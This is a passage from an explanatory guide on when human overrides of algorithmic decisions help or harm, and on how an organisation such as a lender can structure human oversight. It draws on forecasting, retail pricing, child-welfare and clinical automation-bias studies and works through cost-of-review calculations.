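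The test shows that the doctors have useful knowledge, but their overrides may still do more harm than good. A hospital might do best to add a question about blood thinners to the score. Matching pairs are hard to find when a model uses hundreds of facts. The test also does not account for the possibility that the decision itself changes the outcome, as treatment in hospital can.

### Measure what each adjustment adds to a forecast

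Sales forecasts are easier to check, because the company learns its actual sales whatever the planner predicted. Companies can measure forecast value added, which is the error of the system's forecast minus the error after a person has adjusted it. A positive number means the adjustment helped. The first line of this example comes from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007); the second is invented.

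| System's forecast | Adjusted forecast | Actual sales | Error before | Error after | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 600 | 500 | 520 | 80 | 20 | +60 |

The planner comes out 10 units ahead on these two products, but would have gained 60 by leaving the first forecast alone.

Real planners choose when to step in only slightly better than this example suggests. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to make the forecast worse. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the system lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or weak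 cues instead.

Fildes and Goodwin had found the same difference between upward and downward adjustments in four British-based companies. They blamed optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. At three of the companies, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Together, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, but it would have fallen by more than 20 points if planners had made only the downward ones. Small adjustments mostly wasted time. Large ones did better, probably because planners need nerve to make them and so wait for a good reason.

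A company can correct for a planner's usual errors. If a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, the company can halve the next one. This makes more sense than banning all upward adjustments, since some products really are about to sell more. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them.

The fourth company, a retailer, shows how the measure can mislead. Its planners' upward adjustments seemed to raise the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But nobody at the company had clearly defined "forecast", and the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales. An organisation should check what its experts are trying to achieve before it scores them.

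### Overrides in shops: forecasts, stock and prices

Forecasts are only a means to an end, so some researchers have measured how overrides affect profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes a trial at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but reduced it for mature and declining products.

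A later trial at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result overall. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that letting merchants override the sales forecast raised profitability by an average of 4.92%. The merchants changed only this forecast, which an algorithm then used to manage the stock. This may explain the difference, since the merchants supplied what they knew and left the calculation to the algorithm, much as Dawes recommended. But the two trials also differed in other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

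The second trial also shows how much private information a person needs before an adjustment helps. If the system's forecast has error *e* and the merchant adjusts it by *a*, the new error is *e* + *a*, and its square is *e*² + 2*ea* + *a*². The adjustment always adds *a*², so it improves the forecast only if 2*ea* is negative and larger than *a*² in size. This means the adjustment has to go in the right direction and be less than twice as large as the error. If the forecast is 80 units too high, cutting it by 100 helps, but cutting it by 200 leaves it 120 too low.

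The same condition applies on average over many products. In the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the scatter in the merchants' adjustments added about 2,360 to the average squared error. But the adjustments also tended to offset the system's errors, which removed about 4,130, for a net improvement of about 1,770. If they had been just as scattered but had offset less than half as much error, they would have made the forecasts worse, even though the merchants knew something useful.

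In both trials, people helped with growing products. In the second, merchants' changes cut a scaled measure of squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for these products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. A new product has little sales history for a system to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge helps more.

The gain from overrides also depended on how much a product earned. The 20% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the total gain, perhaps because merchants take more care over the products that matter most. In three of the lower-earning tenths of products, overrides reduced profit. The chain could probably have earned more, and saved its merchants some work, by leaving those products to the system.

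*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested at the online fashion retailer Zalando whether a company can tell good overrides from bad ones before they take effect. An algorithm sets a price for each product in each country. Category managers, who know the fashion trends in their part of the range, can override it with a larger discount. But they apply the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

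The researchers ranked the managers' overrides by comparing the profit margin the company expected at the manager's price with the margin it expected at the algorithm's price. Their first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, all with overrides that ranked in the bottom half. For 15 days they blocked the overrides for a random group of these products, without telling the managers. Prices in that group were 30% higher than where the overrides went ahead, and revenue was 60% lower, but profit was 237% higher. (The last figure is probably so large because these products were making little profit at the managers' prices.)

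The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in a random group for 13 days. Among the products that managers had wanted to reprice, revenue fell by 38%, but profit did not change significantly overall. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, as in the first experiment, though the increase was not statistically significant.

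So Zalando would do better to filter overrides than to allow or forbid them all. However, two weeks is a short time in fashion retail. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price in October may need a much bigger discount in January, and neither experiment would have recorded that loss.

### Child-welfare workers and the scores they resisted

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. The tool miscalculated some scores, often because a database query wrongly returned zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers had seen with the scores they should have seen.

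Workers had partly compensated for the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since social workers offered services in more than half of the underscored cases they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

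Workers were less successful when the score was too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label, and still investigated 57% of those labelled by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and had learned the job before the tool existed. People hired since might not have the same skill. Most of the errors were also small. Catching a faulty score is easier than improving on a sound one, so this study doesn't contradict the one on bail judges. But it does show that reviewers who add little accuracy when the system works may still protect people when it fails.

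Two later trials tested scores in actual use. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children, in which teams of social workers in a US county could see a risk score for a random selection of families. Where the teams had the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families than before and didn't simply pick the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which summed up a family's history, left them more time to consider what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

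*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities.

These results are encouraging, but they compare people who have a score with people who don't. To justify overrides, we need to compare people who have a score with the score alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't legally let the algorithm decide, so they estimated what would have happened if it had chosen the riskiest 30% of children for investigation. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom the workers investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have come to no extra harm. The workers with the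 score still did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Using the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families, apparently without protecting those children any better.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally assign cases to analysts. When an algorithm assigned the cases instead, the share that analysts finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. An organisation therefore can't assume that its algorithm will make better decisions than its staff.

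### Decide who may override, and in which cases

An organisation should let staff override the model where its records show that overrides help, and limit overrides where they don't. A single average for all overrides can lead it to the wrong decision. Suppose the lender's officers approved 600 applicants whom the model would have refused, and loans of this kind lose money if more than 8% go bad.

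| Officer's reason | Loans | Went bad | Bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job, confirmed with the employer | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Good impression of the applicant | 400 | 56 | 14% |
| Total | 600 | 64 | 10.7% |

If the lender looked only at the total, it would ban these overrides and lose 200 good loans. The breakdown suggests that it should keep the first kind and stop the second. It can separate the two kinds only if officers record their reasons at the time. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

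Overrides are harder to judge when an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, because the lender can't see whether that person would have repaid. The lender could give the loan anyway in a random tenth of these cases, leaving out any where the officer has found fraud or the applicant clearly can't afford the loan. This will cost some money, but otherwise the lender may never find out whether its officers are turning away good customers.

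Comparing individual officers takes much more data than comparing reasons for overrides. An officer who decided by coin toss would have about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 of 20 overrides right. The chance of getting at least 120 of 200 right is about three in a thousand. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues thought most of their estimates were too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably. The lender should therefore start by comparing kinds of case, and judge individual officers only after they have built up a long record on comparable files.

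An officer whose overrides do harm may improve with feedback on the results. If not, the lender can narrow that officer's discretion, for instance by requiring each override to cite a decisive fact that a colleague can verify, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The lender could also copy Zalando and use past overrides to predict which new ones are likely to be mistakes.

Blocking those overrides outright would create a legal problem that Zalando didn't have with its prices, because a refusal that the officer had no power to change may count as a solely automated decision. It would be safer to send doubtful overrides to a second officer with full authority to decide.

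The lender will also have to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model. If the new version uses data on applicants' future jobs, officers who improved decisions by asking about those jobs will have less to add. Officers who check whether the jobs are real may still be useful.

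## Choose a form of oversight

Even a loan officer whose overrides are usually right can correct only the decisions they review. So the lender must decide which of its 10,000 monthly decisions a person reviews, whether the review happens before the applicant hears the result, and what the reviewer can do. There are seven common ways to arrange this, and most organisations will need several.

### Approve every decision

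Under this arrangement, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. Baum and Laux call this person a "gate". A gate can catch any error that is visible in a single file, including a rare one that nobody expected.

It is also the most expensive form. If an officer spends 15 minutes on each file, 10,000 files a month take 2,500 hours, which is full-time work for about 16 people. A lender that can't afford this will be tempted to shorten the reviews, and then approval easily becomes routine.

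In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers, or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the system. The workshops were small, and people may prefer a method that doesn't catch more errors.

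### Watch the system and be able to stop it

A "switch", by contrast, is a person who can stop or redirect a system that otherwise carries on without them. The two forms of oversight can look almost the same on screen. An officer might see a request to approve a refusal letter, or a notice that the letter will go out in ten minutes unless they stop it. If the officer is at lunch, the letter goes out only in the second case.

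One person can watch many decisions this way. Baum and Laux give the example of an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots through a dashboard and camera feeds. At the lender, a manager could watch the hourly refusal rate and hold back the letters if it jumped from 20% to 35%. This catches breakdowns and sudden changes, but the manager is unlikely to notice a single wrong refusal.

Monitoring fails when the system acts faster than a person can react, or when the person stops paying attention. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. An automatic alarm helps if someone has thought about which changes should trigger it.

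Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) currently keep a person in the loop, and many expect to switch to monitoring as their confidence grows. Confidence alone is a poor reason to switch, because a year without reported errors may only mean that reviewers stopped looking for them.

### Set goals and limits in advance

People can also decide beforehand what the system may do. The lender might set the cut-off score, forbid automatic loans above €20,000, and require the model to pass every application with a missing payslip to an officer. Such limits take almost no effort per decision and work however fast the system runs, so they are especially useful for AI agents.

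Baum and Laux use the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver can't intervene in time, but may be able to adjust how close an obstacle must be before the car brakes. They count this adjustment as human involvement in the running system only if people can look at how the system behaves and revise the limits. Otherwise, the setting is part of the design.

Limits cap the damage from errors but don't reveal them. A model allowed to approve loans of up to €20,000 can still wrongly refuse a thousand people. The limits can also be wrong, as was Robodebt's income averaging, a rule that officials had set in advance.

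### Review only the uncertain cases

The lender could use two cut-offs instead of one. The model approves applicants above the upper cut-off and refuses those below the lower one, and officers decide the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to choose the cut-offs that give the highest number of correct decisions for a fixed number of reviews. Repeating this for different numbers of reviews shows how much each extra batch would improve accuracy.

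*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that an organisation with a fixed budget should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save, and work down the list. Each further review is expected to save less, and the organisation should stop when the expected saving reaches zero, even if the reviewers still have time.

All this requires the model's probabilities to be roughly right. If it gives each of a thousand applicants an 80% chance of repaying, about 800 of them should repay. Otherwise the doubtful cases it sends to officers may not be the ones it gets wrong.

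Queues are another difficulty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the number of cases already waiting. On a busy Monday, it may then be efficient for the lender to let the model decide a case that an officer would have decided on a quiet Thursday. But identical applications would then be treated unequally again, which the lender bought the model to avoid.

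Reviewers may also draw conclusions from the fact that a case was referred to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems described on paper. The researchers focused on diagnoses that an AI system mostly got wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and clinicians were told that it was deferring to them, they were right 55% of the time.

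Withholding bad advice therefore seems better than showing it, but it may still lead to errors. Clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed when the system deferred, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. A loan officer might similarly hold it against an applicant that the model couldn't decide.

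### Check a sample afterwards

Reviewing a random sample of finished decisions is the cheapest way to look for the model's high-confidence errors, because every decision has the same chance of selection, whatever its confidence score. The review comes too late to help the applicants in the sample unless the lender can reverse their decisions, but it can protect later applicants.

Suppose staff check 200 decisions a month. If a fault spoils 1% of decisions, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one example. If staff recognise only half of the errors they look at, their chance of finding one falls to 63%. If a fault spoils 0.1% of decisions, the sample has only an 18% chance of containing an example.

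An error-free sample must also be large to show that errors are rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads documents such as invoices and payslips, calculates that an organisation must check about 2,995 cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. By the same formula, it needs 299 error-free cases for a rate below 1%. The numbers are higher if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from a single supplier do.

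Random checks can also be a better basis than a system's confidence for letting it act alone. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes that analysts keep deciding cases in a given range of fraud scores until recent random audits show that automatic approval or blocking is safe there. Deng simulated this on three financial datasets, assuming that fraud patterns stayed the same. The method automated 67% to 84% of cases, but people still had to review 24% to 46%, because they also audited some of the automated decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while adding too many eventually increased the workload.

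Deng also proves that past audits can't establish today's error rate without an assumption about how quickly the risk changes. This is a serious problem for a lender, because a loan approved today may not go bad for a year or more.

Sampling works well alongside a review of suspicious cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits. In one version people reviewed only the cases an AI system had flagged, and in another they also carried out ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged only some of the errors it could detect, adding ordinary reviews raised the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 25. When it flagged all of them, ordinary reviews still raised the number from 21 to 27, because they could find errors in unflagged cases.

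### Let people appeal

The applicant often knows what went wrong. For example, someone who entered their monthly salary as their annual income can explain the mistake in one phone call. The lender also pays to review only the cases that applicants bring to it.

Appeals miss errors that affect people who don't know how to appeal, are afraid to, or give up. They also miss errors in the applicant's favour, such as a loan that should have been refused, because the applicant has no reason to appeal. Unless somebody looks for a pattern in successful appeals and acts on it, each one corrects only a single decision, as happened under Robodebt. Gaube and colleagues describe a more useful arrangement, in which a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained.

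### Add a second independent reader

Two people can judge the same file without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each catches half of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If either person can override the model, they catch 75% of the wrong decisions but wrongly change about 4% of the right ones. If both must agree to an override, they catch 25% and wrongly change 0.04%. The lender should choose the first rule if missed errors do more harm, and the second if unnecessary changes do.

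These figures depend on the readers being independent. If both miss the same errors, the second reader adds only cost. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a similar problem between a person and an AI system. In that model, when their information overlaps heavily and the person mistakes the overlap for confirmation, using the AI alone is better once it is more capable than the person. A second officer probably adds little by reading the same screen and score as the first, but may add more by examining the applicant's bank statements before seeing the score.

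Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist who examines a mammogram and the patient's history could. An intensive-care doctor who has worked with an AI warning system for years may have learned to judge danger by the system's criteria, so the doctor's judgement may not be independent even when they override the system.

A second reading doubles the work of review, so it makes sense mainly for a few serious decisions. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm most biometric matches before anyone acts on them.

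### Give each layer of oversight to somebody

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, they track results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they check whether the system meets legal and contractual obligations and can require changes if it doesn't.

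One of their examples is an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager checks the sound and transcript of each interview and can ignore the score. A technician tracks different groups' scores over time. A compliance officer decides whether the differences that colleagues report are unfair, and can stop the system. Writing down these roles showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

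The manager can't do the technician's job by reviewing each file more carefully, because bias against a group is a difference between rates, which can't be seen in a single file. For example, the lender might refuse 10% of applicants from one district and 14% of applicants with similar records from another.

The lender needs many cases to be sure of such a gap. If 10 of 100 applicants from one district are refused and 14 of 100 from the other, the difference could easily be chance, but 250 and 350 refusals among 2,500 applicants from each almost certainly aren't. A gap that size gives the systemic overseers a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because the districts may differ in some relevant way that the comparison left out. To compare groups by characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, the lender may first need to find a lawful way to learn who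 belongs to which group.

### Cost the lender's reviews

A review is worth its cost if the errors it corrects are worth more than the errors it adds plus the reviewer's time:

*e·d·L* > (1 − *e*)·*f·L* + *c*

Here *e* is the model's error rate, *d* is the detection rate (the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch), *f* is the false override rate (the share of right decisions that they change), *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of a review. The lender has to measure *d* and *f*, because an inaccurate guess can easily reverse the result.

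Suppose the model is wrong in 4% of cases, and officers catch half of its errors but wrongly change 2% of its right decisions. Suppose also that a wrong decision costs €2,000 and a review costs €10. On average, a review then prevents €40 of losses (0.04 × 0.5 × €2,000) but causes €38.40 of new ones (0.96 × 0.02 × €2,000). After the €10 cost of the review, the lender loses €8.40 per case, or €84,000 a month.

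Now suppose officers review only the 1,000 cases where the model's confidence is lowest, and the model is wrong in 20% of these. On average, each review prevents €200 in losses, causes €32 in losses and costs €10, so the lender gains €158,000 a month.

| Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Cost of reviews | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 192 | €100,000 | −€84,000 |
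| The 1,000 least certain | 100 | 16 | €10,000 | +€158,000 |
| The other 9,000 | 100 | 176 | €90,000 | −€242,000 |

Reviewing every decision corrects twice as many errors as reviewing only the uncertain ones. But it also changes 192 correct decisions to wrong ones, so €100,000 of work reduces the total number of errors by only eight.

Rearranging the formula gives the error rate at which a review breaks even:

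*e* = (*f* + *c*/*L*) / (*d* + *f*) = (0.02 + 0.005) / 0.52 ≈ 4.8%

The lender should therefore send a case to an officer when the model's chance of being wrong is above about 4.8%, whether that produces 700 cases or 1,500. Making reviews free would lower this threshold only to 3.8%, because officers would still change some right decisions to wrong ones. More accurate reviews would help far more. If officers wrongly changed only 1% of right decisions, reviewing all 10,000 cases would gain €108,000 instead of losing €84,000. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would still gain more, at €174,000.

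The break-even rate also depends on the cost of a wrong decision. It is 7.7% if that cost is €500 and 3.9% if it is €20,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives an equivalent rule and concludes that no single confidence cut-off suits every kind of case. If reviews are expensive enough, no case is worth reviewing. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves this for reviewers who never make mistakes. With the lender's officers and a €2,000 loss, no case is worth reviewing if a review costs more than €480, even when the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

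Officers may find the uncertain cases hard too, but the 1,000 reviews still pay for themselves if officers catch more than 10.5% of the errors. At the original detection rate, the reviews pay for themselves as long as officers overturn fewer than about 12% of the right decisions. A second reader who can also override the model would raise the monthly gain from €158,000 to about €217,000 if the two officers make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the gain would fall to €148,000.

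The formula also applies to appeals. If a reviewer reverses 80% of wrong refusals but also 25% of right ones, at least 24% of the appealed refusals must be wrong for the reviewer to correct more errors than they introduce.

### Allow for what the calculation omits

**Duties to the applicant.** The formula treats a hearing that doesn't change the decision only as a cost, but the applicant may have a right to it. Data protection law can require the lender to involve a person in the decision, or to let the applicant ask for this, even when reviews lose money. The lender should first work out what it owes applicants, then use the formula to decide on any further reviews.

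A wrong approval and a wrong refusal rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender €5,000 in unpaid debt and a wrong refusal costs it €500 in lost profit. With the same officers and a model that is wrong in 20% of uncertain cases, reviewing an uncertain approval gains the lender €482 on average. Reviewing an uncertain refusal loses it €40 on average, because the officer will occasionally approve a bad loan. A lender that considered only its own money would therefore review uncertain approvals but not uncertain refusals. But a wrong refusal also hurts the applicant, and if the lender values that harm at just over €400 per wrong refusal, reviewing the refusals becomes worthwhile too.

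**Confident errors.** Half of the model's 400 errors are among the 9,000 cases that officers don't review, and a poor measure of uncertainty could leave even more of them unreviewed. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a common method on 15 datasets. The model lists every answer it can't rule out, and a person decides the case unless exactly one answer remains. The usual version is designed to include the true answer in 90% of cases, but it can meet this target by doing well on the common outcome and badly on the rare one. It included the true answer for only 58% of credit card customers who defaulted and for less than 1% of failures of a truck component.

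Setting a separate target for each outcome raised both figures to about 90%. But across all the datasets, this version sent an average of 38% of cases to people, compared with 12.5% for the usual one. Singh and colleagues also found that, under their standard cost assumptions, passing cases to people saved money only while the reviewers' error rate was below 18%. A lender that adopts the method will need more officers, and they will need to be accurate. The lender will still need to check a random sample of the unreviewed cases, since the model may be wrong in ways that no measure of its uncertainty reveals.

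**The mix of cases.** The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they may change when the lender changes which cases officers see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for passing uncertain cases to people often pass on an unbalanced mix. The researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the galaxies were smooth, but 62% when nine in ten were. When most of the galaxies were not smooth, people instead did worse on the ones that were not smooth.

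Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people begin to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. A loan officer who has refused fifteen applicants in a row might approve the next one just because of that run. The study's participants weren't experts and got no feedback, so loan officers may be less affected. But if the detection rate on the uncertain cases fell from 50% to 30%, the monthly gain would drop from €158,000 to €78,000. The lender should measure its officers on the mix of cases they will get, and warn them that the mix may be uneven.

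### Match the form to the decision

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) bases the role of an AI system on the risk and complexity of the task. An organisation choosing a form of oversight also needs to consider whether it can undo the decision, how many decisions it makes, and how long each can wait.

The lender makes many decisions, can reverse most of them, and can let an applicant wait a day. It could set limits on what the model may do, have officers decide the uncertain cases, and check a random sample of the rest. It should also let anyone appeal, and have somebody monitor refusal rates across groups. It could reserve second readers for its largest loans.

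| Form | Stakes of each decision | Can the organisation undo it? | Volume | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | High | No, or only at great cost | Low | Enough to study each case |
| Watch and be able to stop | Moderate; high if stopping prevents most of the harm | Partly; a quick stop limits the damage | High and continuous | Enough for a person to notice and react |
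| Set limits in advance | Any | Either; most important if it can't | Any | None needed when the system acts |
| Review uncertain cases | Moderate to high | Either, if the model's confident errors are rare or limits contain them | High | Hours or days for the uncertain cases |
| Sample afterwards | Low, or higher if combined with other forms | Yes | High | None needed before the decision |
| Appeal | Moderate to high for the person affected | Yes, or the decision can wait for the appeal | Any, if few people appeal | Enough for the person to respond before serious harm |
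| Second independent reader | Very high | No, or only at great cost | Low, or a small selection from many | Enough for two separate readings |

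## Design the review so that people judge for themselves

The lender's cost estimate assumed that officers catch half of the model's errors and wrongly change 2% of its right decisions. Both rates depend partly on how the lender designs the review. An officer who sees the model's answer before opening the file may catch fewer errors than the same officer would without it. Some obvious remedies, such as explaining the model's answer or asking for the officer's opinion first, have had mixed results in experiments.

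### How a capable reviewer comes to accept a wrong output

Automation bias can affect even diligent, knowledgeable people. A loan officer who has decided well for years may be swayed if the screen already shows "refuse" when they open a file.

People who see the model's answer first anchor on it and adjust too little. A loan officer who sees a refusal looks for the reason behind it instead of asking whether the applicant can repay. Most files contain a plausible reason, such as a short employment history or a high card balance, and the officer stops looking once the refusal makes sense. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI system's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

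Each correct output then adds to the officer's trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
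|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the wrongly labelled mammograms. A product that erred this often would probably not stay in use, so the percentages don't apply to a real clinic. But users of a real product would see a much longer run of correct answers before the first error.

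Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. Physicians scored 14 percentage points lower when the model's recommendations for their group contained errors than when they had none. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of that gap may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

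Officers also find it hard to keep looking for errors that are rare. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases and an officer catches half of its errors, the officer finds one in every 50 files, which takes 12.5 hours at 15 minutes a file. If the lender reduces the model's error rate to 1%, the officer finds one error every 50 hours.

Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, explains in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that employees put in less effort when they realise a careful review will probably find nothing. Motivating them therefore becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose an officer needs more than €5 to make a careful check worth the effort, and the lender pays a bonus for each error caught. The bonus multiplied by the chance of catching an error must then exceed €5. With the 4% model that chance is 2%,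 so the bonus must be more than €250. With the 1% model it must be more than €1,000. The lender would also have to deduct something when the officer overrides a correct decision, or the bonus would encourage needless overrides.

Finally, agreeing with the model is usually safer for the officer. An officer who overrides the model has to give a reason and may be blamed if the loan goes bad, but will rarely hear again about a wrong refusal they let stand.

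Doctors may face similar pressure from the courts. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In the experiment for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the AI system had recommended a standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. The title suggests that following the advice could count in the doctor's favour. The participants gave opinions on an invented case, not verdicts in a real one, but doctors who expect to be blamed for disagreeing with AI still have a reason to follow its advice.

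These causes need different remedies. Hiding the model's answer until the officer has judged the case may reduce anchoring, but it won't help an officer who fears the consequences of overriding the model.

### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

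| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the combination did worse than using whichever of the two was better. Two tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. An AI system was right 73% of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when classifying pictures of birds. People alone judged about 55% of the reviews correctly, and people with the AI about 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

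Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which would explain the pattern, though they didn't test this directly. The pattern is discouraging for anyone who adds reviewers to a very accurate model. AI systems have also improved greatly since 2023, so they probably now outperform people at more of the tasks in these experiments.

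If an officer has to decide anyway, for legal or other reasons, the review should be compared with officers deciding without the model. If the lender could let the model decide alone, officers have to improve on the model's decisions, but only in the cases they review. A model that does better than officers across all 10,000 applications may still do worse than they do on the 1,000 where it is least certain.

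The meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspect that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave participants the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback).

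Berger and colleagues re-analysed the results by whether participants got feedback. With explanations and feedback, people using AI tended to outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (effect size *g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than that baseline (*g* = −0.31). One plausible reason is that people have to see some outcomes to learn which kinds of explanation come with wrong answers. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

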